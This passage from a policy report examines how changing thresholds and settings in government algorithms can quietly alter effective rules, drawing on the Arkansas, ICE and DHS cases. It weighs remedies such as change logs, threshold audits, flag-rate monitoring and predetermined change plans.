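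The department held a public rulemaking before the switch, but its notice concerned the merger of two home-care programs, and the plaintiffs said it never disclosed the new way of allocating hours. According to Midpage (2017), a case-summary site, the department answered that it had substantially complied with the state's notice law and that beneficiaries knew about the change anyway. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected the plaintiffs' hours, because they were likely to win on the question of notice.

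The plaintiffs won in May 2018. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says the trial court found that the notice had not referred to "the specific nature and significance of the change". Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it had properly adopted the rule.

The courts did not rule that the algorithm gave people too few hours, and they did not consider later adjustments to it. The case therefore does not settle whether the department would have needed a second notice if it had announced the tiers properly and then cut two hours from each a year later. The department would find it hard to call such a cut internal procedure, though, since it would directly reduce what people received.

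Within a week of Griffen's ruling, the department readopted the algorithm through an emergency rule, which state law allows without public notice if there is "imminent peril" to health, safety or welfare. It argued that the ruling had caused the emergency by leaving it unable to assess anyone. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018), Griffen blocked this rule too, because people would probably have lost hours before they could comment. He later held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court* reports that the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt order by 5 to 2 in 2019, finding that the emergency rule had complied with his ruling. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department seemed to have circumvented the order.

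Meanwhile, the department had used the ordinary procedure, with public comments and five hearings, and Griffen lifted his ban in October 2018. Brown and colleagues say public pressure led to a clearer version of the algorithm and then to its abandonment. A different method replaced it in January 2019. By April, about 30 people had told Legal Aid of Arkansas, which had brought the lawsuit, that they had lost their place in the program under the new assessment.

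*The Automated Administrative State* argues that scholars have mostly asked how automation can satisfy existing legal requirements, such as due process, and have neglected more structural criticism. Arkansas illustrates why that matters. Proper notice gave critics a chance to be heard, but the law would have let the department keep the algorithm after hearing them.

Notice and comment also can't stop a rule from drifting when nobody changes anything, but the constitutional right to due process sometimes can. Idaho used a budget tool to decide how much to spend on home care for people with disabilities. The state knew the tool needed recalibrating every year to reflect current costs, but didn't do it. Brown and colleagues list this among the failures that led a federal court to find the system unconstitutional in 2016. As in Hacker's example of the minimum wage, the tool became less adequate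 because it wasn't updated as costs changed.

### An unwritten policy in New York

The lawsuit that Hellerstein decided began in February 2020, almost three years after ICE's risk tool stopped recommending release. The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organization, argued that ICE's New York office had an unannounced policy of detaining nearly everyone it arrested. Federal law requires an individual decision for each person.

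ICE denied that the policy existed. It said that officers considered each case and that the plaintiffs could point to no memo or regulation requiring officers to refuse release. Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy from the results alone. The office's release rate had fallen from more than 30% to about 2%. ICE said that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in fiscal 2019 involved people with convictions or pending charges, but it did not argue that this share had jumped in 2017.

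ICE never claimed that such a policy would be lawful, so the case depended mostly on whether the policy existed. The court identified the policy, an effective rule in this report's terms, from case data. Hellerstein concluded that it was unlawful, "at least without notice-and-comment rule making", and ordered the office not to treat people in any way "more stringent or more onerous" than it had before 6 June 2017.

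The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether ICE needed public comment to reprogram the tool. It is also hard to repeat. The plaintiffs had almost seven years of data from a separate lawsuit. The people detained could not have noticed the pattern themselves because, as The Intercept reported, they received only a form stating that ICE had decided to detain them. The fall in releases from 30% to 2% was also unusually large. If releases had fallen only to 25%, ICE could plausibly have attributed the change to the mix of people it arrested.

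Federal immigration law also restricts court orders that protect a whole group of people. Hellerstein thought he could still order ICE to follow the law. But the Supreme Court interpreted the restriction more broadly in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), so another judge probably couldn't issue the same order today.

The plaintiffs returned to court before the end of 2020, alleging that ICE had defied the order. A settlement in 2022 secured "the right to a fair release assessment" (The Bronx Defenders, *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*). But the plaintiffs' lawyers later said that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). They put the detention rate at 99.8%, which implies about 500 people. Most of those months were before President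 Trump returned to office, so his orders cannot explain the whole pattern. The plaintiffs won an order enforcing the settlement (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*).

### Talbert's test for software

Hellerstein looked at how an agency had decided thousands of cases. Talbert proposes a test that applies to the software itself, under which the design of a system may count as a rule if it meets three conditions:

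- Officials must use the system for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
- Its design limits which legally permissible lines of reasoning they can follow, and does so across cases.
- Its output becomes part of the official record that courts review.

Where all three hold, Talbert wants agencies to disclose the design features that guide decisions, such as the order of the steps and the conditions for moving from one to the next. They wouldn't have to publish source code. Talbert also wants them to consider whether a major change needs notice and comment.

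Disability examiners must use the Social Security Administration's eCAT program, and its explanations reach the courts, so it clearly meets the first and last conditions. Whether it meets the second is less certain, and depends on whether examiners could properly have relied in some cases on the rule that version 9.0 blocked. If they could, the program removed a permissible line of reasoning, but otherwise it only prevented an error.

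Talbert considers ICE's removal of the "release" recommendation a stronger example because it eliminated an outcome. But that change may not meet the test's condition about court records, since Evans and Koulish found that immigration judges did not see the tool's results. This is a weakness in the test, because an agency could avoid it by keeping the software's output out of the record. A recommendation may influence officials whether or not a judge reads it.

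### Should threshold changes be exempt?

Talbert would exclude "threshold adjustments" that neither alter the available reasoning nor materially affect outcomes. This is sensible for small changes. In the model of the benefits agency, raising the threshold from 2.00 to 2.01 spares about 53 honest people a year, and hardly anyone would want a public consultation about that. Some larger changes also leave the rule unchanged, such as raising the threshold because fraud has become rarer.

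But lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 sends investigators to about 4,300 more honest people each year. Because this change materially affects outcomes, Talbert's exclusion wouldn't cover it. The change could still fail the test's condition about reasoning, however, because investigators remain free to reason about each claim as they did before.

ICE's history suggests how an agency might avoid public comment by changing a setting instead of a rule. Under a new danger threshold in 2014, some people with traffic offences lost their recommendation for release. The plaintiffs in New York also alleged that ICE began to categorize longstanding residents as high risks in 2017, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. If ICE had needed public comment to delete "release" from the tool, it could have left the option in place and set the thresholds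 so that nobody qualified.

Small changes can also add up, as the tolerances in the benefits agency's pipeline did. An exemption for minor changes would therefore have to depend on how much each new version differs from the last one open to public comment, not just from the previous version.

The exemption for minor changes is sound if "minor" describes a change's effect, but not if every threshold change counts as minor. A simple measure of that effect is how many people the agency would treat differently under the new setting.

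### Substantial modification in the EU

The Administrative Procedure Act applies only to federal agencies, so it couldn't stop an insurer or a social media company from moving a threshold. The European Union's AI Act covers companies as well as public authorities, though it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows. The AI Act calls a change large enough to need a new check a "substantial modification."

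The Act's strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, migration and access to essential services. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether the system meets these requirements, which include accuracy and human oversight. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

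A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

A change of threshold can easily fail to meet this definition. Suppose the benefits agency's system is high-risk, and the vendor's original assessment covers every threshold from 1.5 to 2.5. The agency could then lower its threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 without making a substantial modification, although it would investigate almost three times as many honest people. Lowering it to 1.4 would be unplanned, but would count as a substantial modification only if it also affected compliance or changed the system's purpose. Vendors therefore have an incentive to plan for a wide range of thresholds.

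This is reasonable for a law that treats AI systems largely as products. The vendor has tested the system across a range of settings, and the customer uses one of them. The assessment isn't meant to determine whether the customer has authority to change its policy on whom to investigate. A fall in the fraud rate would not count as a modification, because nobody has changed the system. The Act does separately require providers to monitor how their high-risk systems perform after sale.

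None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, migration and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

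Systems already on the market by then are exempt from these requirements until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026). A new threshold probably isn't a significant change in design, so a company could use an older system to apply a new standard for years without having to meet the requirements.

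### The cost of treating every setting as a rule

If every changed setting needed notice and comment, agencies would struggle to maintain their software. Colorado's 900 incorrect rules accumulated over 31 months, or about one a day. US agencies usually have to publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Applying that to every correction would have kept cancer patients off Medicaid for longer so that the public could comment on an error. Agencies might also stop improving a system if each improvement took months of work.

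The delay in Arkansas affected people who needed care. Soon after Griffen's ban, the state had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. By the time he lifted it, the backlog had grown to almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 assessments. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, argued that the department could have let nurses allocate hours in the meantime, as they had before 2016. Department officials said federal guidance had ruled this out.

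In a related argument about court hearings, Citron points out that having experts examine software can be expensive, but once they have corrected an error, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. The expense should therefore be weighed against all the cases the software will decide. Suppose a public consultation costs the benefits agency $500,000 (an invented figure). If the agency handles 100,000 claims a year and keeps the new threshold for five years, the consultation costs $1 a claim. If it changes the threshold every month and consults each time, the cost is $60 a claim.

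Consultation is therefore practical for settings that stay in place for years but hard to justify for those that need frequent adjustment. Corrections that bring code back into line with a statute have the best claim to an exemption from consultation, because the faulty version was never lawful. But people outside the agency would need a way to check that a change really was a correction. Arkansas, after all, presented its switch from nurses to an algorithm as part of a merger of two programs.

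## Can change logs, threshold audits and limits agreed in advance keep a rule in place?

An agency that adjusts its software every month can't hold a public consultation each time, but it can record each change, measure its effect and agree on limits in advance. Engineers already do similar things to keep systems running. To protect a rule, someone with authority over it also has to learn which people the agency now treats differently.

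### A change log

A change log is a dated record of every change to a system. Software for managing code already records who edited which file and when, so a basic log takes almost no extra work, but a director couldn't tell from it what the new number means. The entry below is what the invented benefits agency might write if it lowered its threshold.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 March |
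| Change | Threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 |
| Written rule it applies | "Reasonable suspicion" |
| Reason | New investigators have started work |
| Effect on last year's claims | 7,930 flagged instead of 3,230; precision 17% instead of 31% |
| Total effect since the last approved version | The same |
| Signed by | Lead engineer; director of benefits policy |
| Next review | 1 September |

The engineer signs to vouch for the figures, and the director signs to accept the new effective rule. The "total effect" field guards against small changes that add up.

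The agency should retest the pipeline after any change that could alter a score or what staff do with it, such as a new model version, data source, prompt or staffing quota. A log that covered only software settings would not have recorded the change at Britain's tax authority, where a workshop moved a payroll check from the start of an enquiry to the end.

A change log would also stay empty while fraud became rarer. The agency can partly fix this by logging the current flag rate and precision every month, even if no setting has changed.

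Senator Warren's office asked Meta for something close to a change log when it requested details of each regional threshold change. Such records depend on honest entries, but the Robodebt proposal showed that officials may misdescribe a change even to Cabinet. The measured effect of a change is harder to misstate than the reason for it, provided someone other than the person making the change can repeat the measurement.

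### A threshold audit

A threshold audit checks what the cut-offs do and whether they still do what the organization approved. The auditor would:

1. List every cut-off in the pipeline and who may change it, including quotas, vendor defaults and staff targets.
2. Run a fixed set of past cases through the approved version and the current one.
3. Count the cases whose outcome flips, in each direction.
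4. Compare error rates for different groups of people.
5. Check the results against what the organization approved.

Suppose the agency's auditor replays 10,000 old claims through the versions from before and after the retraining described earlier, which left the flag rate unchanged but replaced a third of the people on the list. Both versions flag about 323 claims, so the totals don't show the change, but comparing the two lists shows that 106 claims dropped off and another 106 joined. The auditor can then look at whose claims were added.

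A random sample of old claims may be too small to compare groups. If a group makes up 2% of claimants, a sample of 10,000 claims would include only about 200 from that group, and the system would flag about six of them. The auditor would need to add more claims from small groups.

Replaying a language model takes more work, because its answers vary. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 6.3% of its verdicts when Weng and colleagues reran the same prompt. At that rate, about 630 of 10,000 outcomes would flip without any change to the system. The auditor should therefore run the old version twice, count the flips between the two runs, and attribute only flips beyond that number to the change.

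The agency can count flips without knowing which claims were fraudulent, but to measure error rates it would have to investigate some of the claims the system cleared. In the model, about 1,000 of the 96,770 cleared claims are fraudulent, so checking 1,000 cleared claims at random would find about ten frauds. Chance alone could easily produce a count anywhere from five to eighteen, so the checks would be enough to notice a collapse in the system's performance but not a modest decline.

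These checks also raise a legal problem. The agency may investigate "where there is reasonable suspicion", and random selection gives it none. The agency would need separate authority for the checks, or would have to limit them to records it already holds.

A replay tests the software but not how staff respond to it. Before ICE updated its risk tool in June 2017, a replay would have shown that the new version never recommended release. It could not have shown how many officers would follow the tool's recommendations.

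### Watching the flag rate

Monitoring the flag rate is cheaper than an audit and can run all year. The main design choice is what to compare each month's rate with.

Suppose a larger agency handles 100,000 cases a month and normally flags 3.23% of them. Even if nothing changes, the rate will vary by chance. A common practice is to raise an alarm when a figure is more than three standard errors from its expected value, which here means

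$$3\sqrt{\frac{0.0323 \times 0.9677}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0017,$$

or about 0.17 percentage points. Now suppose the rate creeps up by 0.1 points a month. Leaving chance variation aside, the figures would be:

| Month | Flag rate | Change from previous month | Change from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.23% | | |
| 1 | 3.33% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.43% | 0.10 | **0.20** |
| 12 | 4.43% | 0.10 | **1.20** |

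Each month's rise over the previous month is below 0.17 points, so it passes. After a year, the agency is flagging 1,200 more people a month, and no alarm has gone off. Measured against the fixed baseline, the rise exceeds the limit in the second month. NASA's reviewers, in effect, compared each flight's O-ring damage only with that of earlier flights they had already accepted.

In practice, random variation could delay the baseline alarm until the third month, and it would sometimes set off the month-to-month check too. But staff could easily dismiss a month-to-month alarm as a blip, since the next month's comparison would start from the new, higher rate.

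The check is much weaker when there are fewer cases. An agency with 100,000 cases a year would have a monthly limit of about 0.58 points, and the same creep would take six months to exceed it. For a group that makes up 2% of the larger agency's cases, the limit is about 1.2 points, so the group's flag rate could rise by more than a third without triggering an alarm.

The alarm has to go off when the flag rate falls as well as when it rises. If fraud halved, the flag rate would drop by about half a point, far outside the limit. A manager might take that as good news, although precision would have fallen too. Under a quota, the flag rate stays fixed, so the agency would have to monitor the implied threshold instead.

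Someone has to reset the baseline after an approved change, but a manager tired of alarms could also reset it after an unapproved one. Resets therefore belong in the change log, with the same signatures as any other change.

### Limits agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates medical software, where it faced a similar problem. A company might need to submit a new application each time it retrained an approved device, which discouraged improvements. In December 2022 Congress let companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without applying again.

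According to the FDA's guidance, a plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company expects to make. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, as well as the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The device must keep its intended use, and the company can't release a version that fails the tests.

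The benefits agency could adopt a similar plan. Its vendor might be allowed to retrain the model freely as long as a replay shows that the system flags between 3.0% and 3.5% of claims, finds fraud in at least 28% of those, and changes no more than 1% of the approved version's outcomes. The retrained model in the audit example would fail because it changes 2.1%. The agency would then have to review it before switching, though failing wouldn't make it a bad model.

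Limits can also conflict. If fraud halves and the agency raises its threshold to keep the same level of suspicion, it will flag about 1.3% of claims, below its minimum of 3.0%. An agency writing such a plan therefore has to decide which limit takes precedence, and in doing so define what it means by reasonable suspicion.

The FDA model also relies on a regulator that can reject the limits. If the vendor and the agency's IT department write the limits themselves, they can make them wide enough to allow anything they might want to do. Vendors have reason to do the same under the EU's AI Act.

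Utah has applied the idea to human review. Under a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

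Human review was going to become lighter anyway if the pilot went well, but Utah set the schedule for reducing it before the first patient. Anyone can therefore compare the actual review with the review the state approved. At other organizations, review tends to become lighter informally, as when users of a coding agent gradually stop reading its permission requests.

The number of patients limits what each stage can establish. If the system made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be 37% among the first 100 patients and below 1% among 500. The second stage is therefore much more informative, but in that stage the physician reviews prescriptions only after patients have them. At that rate, a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions (an invented number) would include a mistake only about one week in five or six.

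A review schedule based on patient numbers should also allow review to increase again. If the company replaced the model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would be evidence about a model no longer in use. A cautious plan would restart the count after a major update and return to full review if the weekly sample turned up more than a set number of errors. Occasional sampling may still be adequate for acne creams, but it would be harder to defend for detention or benefit payments.

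### Mandatory audits and public registers

The best evidence on what happens when a law requires audits comes from New York City. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

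The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or has no tool that it covers. Homeland Security relies on a similar exemption when it classifies a tool as low-impact because a person reviews the output.

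Enforcement has been weak as well. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), New York's State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies that the city's enforcement department had already checked. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations where the department had found one.

Even a full audit under this law could miss a new threshold. For a tool that scores candidates, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose men's and women's scores have the same average, but men's have a standard deviation of 1 and women's 0.8. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is a perfect 1.0. The effect on hiring depends on the cut-off:

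| Employer's cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the audit) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 0.45 |

Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If an employer raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5, its ratio would fall far below 0.8, but its published audit would stay the same.

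Public registers list which systems an agency uses, but a system's settings can change while its entry stays the same. Britain made its register mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that it had only 33 entries, though it has grown since. Canada's register lists about 400 systems, but *Bureaucratic Silences* found that the entries give the public little information about the human judgment involved in running the systems.

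Canada also backs its register with stronger rules. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete and publish an impact assessment before it starts using a system, and to update the assessment when the system's "functionality or scope" changes. A new threshold could count as a change in functionality, but a department could argue that the software works exactly as before. A simple fix would be to require an update whenever replaying past cases changes more than a stated share of outcomes.

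In the Canadian assessment, departments answer a questionnaire about their system, and the score puts it into one of four impact levels. In the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards, it can reduce its impact score by 15%. A system that scores 55% of the maximum would then drop to about 47%, which moves it from the third level to the second, where a human decision-maker is no longer required. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but the department's own answers determine whether it gets the reduction.

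### Homeland Security's inventory

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory shows what can go wrong when an organization edits such a list without logging the changes.

In its summer 2026 inventory update, DHS deleted the entry for a Transportation Security Administration assistant that had been in use since December 2024, without giving a reason. ICE moved its licence plate tool from operational back to pilot status, which exempts it from some safeguards, and removed the fields describing those safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". An ICE translation tool turned out to have been running for about a year before the inventory recorded that it was in use. DHS hadn't produced a change log, so FedScoop identified these edits by comparing the new inventory with the January version.

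Entries can be complete and still contain little useful information. FedScoop reported in January that ICE was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, before finishing the impact assessment, the monitoring plan or an appeal process. The later update lists sufficient monitoring as in place but includes no results from it, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE's entry also states that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the app's matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. If so, ICE probably could not run a threshold audit of a tool its officers rely on.

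Outside reviewers have reached different conclusions about DHS's AI inventory because they checked different things. An earlier review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had found that DHS didn't check whether its entries were correct, and one of the two cybersecurity uses listed wasn't AI. In February 2026, GAO found that the new inventory contained the required information. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. GAO was checking whether DHS had filled in the fields, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford were asking whether the public could assess the systems' risks. Neither question covers uses that DHS leaves off the inventory. The department's inspector general found 66 that DHS had left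 out of its public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes.

Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that a Department of Homeland Security directive in effect since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. One ban covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Its text has barely changed since 2025, but one official can now suspend it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, points out that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

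A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and Wilkinson doesn't report that anyone has used one. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a rule written for one technology may fit another badly. But a waiver with no public record would essentially be a hidden decision. Publishing each waiver with an end date would preserve most of the flexibility.

Outsiders also can't assume that the documents will exist later. In August 2026 the National Archives issued guidance that using AI does not automatically create federal records and that there is no "one size fits all" approach to preserving them (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Keeping every chatbot exchange forever would be impractical, but old thresholds, prompts and replay results take up very little space, and nobody can reconstruct last year's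 rule without them. An agency could settle this by classifying its change log as a record from the start.

### Notice from suppliers

An agency can't log a model change it doesn't know about. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, partly addresses this. The clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, requires a supplier to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes a model's output less accurate or truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

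The clause does require notice of some model changes, but the supplier can give it after the change. The seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for companies that buy AI. The supplier must describe the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and any negative effects it found. A June draft would also have required 30 days' advance notice of material changes such as switching model providers, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026).

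The final clause is more useful when a supplier replaces a model. The supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, which is long enough to replay a fixed set of cases on both. The government may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. But Zava explains that if the supplier gets its model from another company and that company withdraws it, the supplier only has to tell the government within five business days and do its best to provide the successor when it becomes available.

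The seven-day duty covers changes for the worse, but a rule can also change when a model improves, as may have happened with Perspective API's toxicity scores. A supplier could reasonably consider such an update an improvement and send no notice. A buyer with its own threshold would want notice of any update that raises or lowers the scores.

The clause also applies only to language models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agents and document tools that handle government data among the products the clause covers. The clause would not cover an ordinary scoring model like the benefits agency's, or a points system like ICE's risk tool.

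The government's right to test a model can be used to press the supplier to change it. The General Services Administration (GSA) clause on AI acquisitions lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause leaves vague. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks this version leaves less room for political misuse than earlier drafts but still lets an official try to "force the hand of a vendor". If a supplier adjusted its model in response, the rule in effect at every agency using that model could change without those agencies taking part in the decision.

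### What the tools miss and what they cost

The table shows how each tool would deal with the main ways the benefits agency's effective rule can change, assuming that staff keep the log honestly and compare the flag rate with a fixed baseline.

| Route | Change log | Flag-rate check | Replay of old cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager lowers the threshold | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Bigger staff means a bigger quota | Only if staffing counts as a change | Catches it | Only if the replay applies the quota |
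| Vendor's update shifts all scores | Only if the vendor gives notice | Catches it | Catches it |
| Retraining reshuffles who is flagged | Records a new version | Misses it | Catches it |
| Fraud becomes rarer | Misses it | Catches a large fall | Misses it |
| System learns from its own past decisions | Records the retraining | May miss it | Misses it if the old labels are wrong |
| Staff treat flagged people more harshly | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

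Investigators' findings and random checks of cleared claims would reveal most of what the three tools miss about fraud. For the last row, the agency would have to track what staff do with flagged cases, as Hausman did with ICE's release decisions.

The main expense is staff time for the 1,000 random checks. If each took as long as a normal investigation, they would add almost a third to the investigators' caseload of 3,230. Running 10,000 old claims through a scoring model takes little computing, and if the agency stores the approved version's scores, it can repeat the comparison even after the vendor retires that version.

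Too many alarms are also a problem, because staff who investigate several false ones may start closing new ones unread. A limit of three standard errors gives a false alarm about once in 30 years for a single monthly figure, but about once in 18 months if the agency monitors 20 groups. Seasonal variation in real claims would make false alarms more frequent. Very strict limits can also block good changes, as one did in Akhtyamov's simulation.

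Britain's police chiefs already knew most of what these tools would have shown them, but they had no limit that somebody else could enforce. Suppose they had agreed with the data protection regulator that no group's false positive rate would exceed 2% in laboratory tests. A threshold of 0.85 meets that limit, with a rate of 1.2% for Black women. At 0.80 that rate is 9.9%, so the chiefs would have had to ask the regulator before using the lower threshold.
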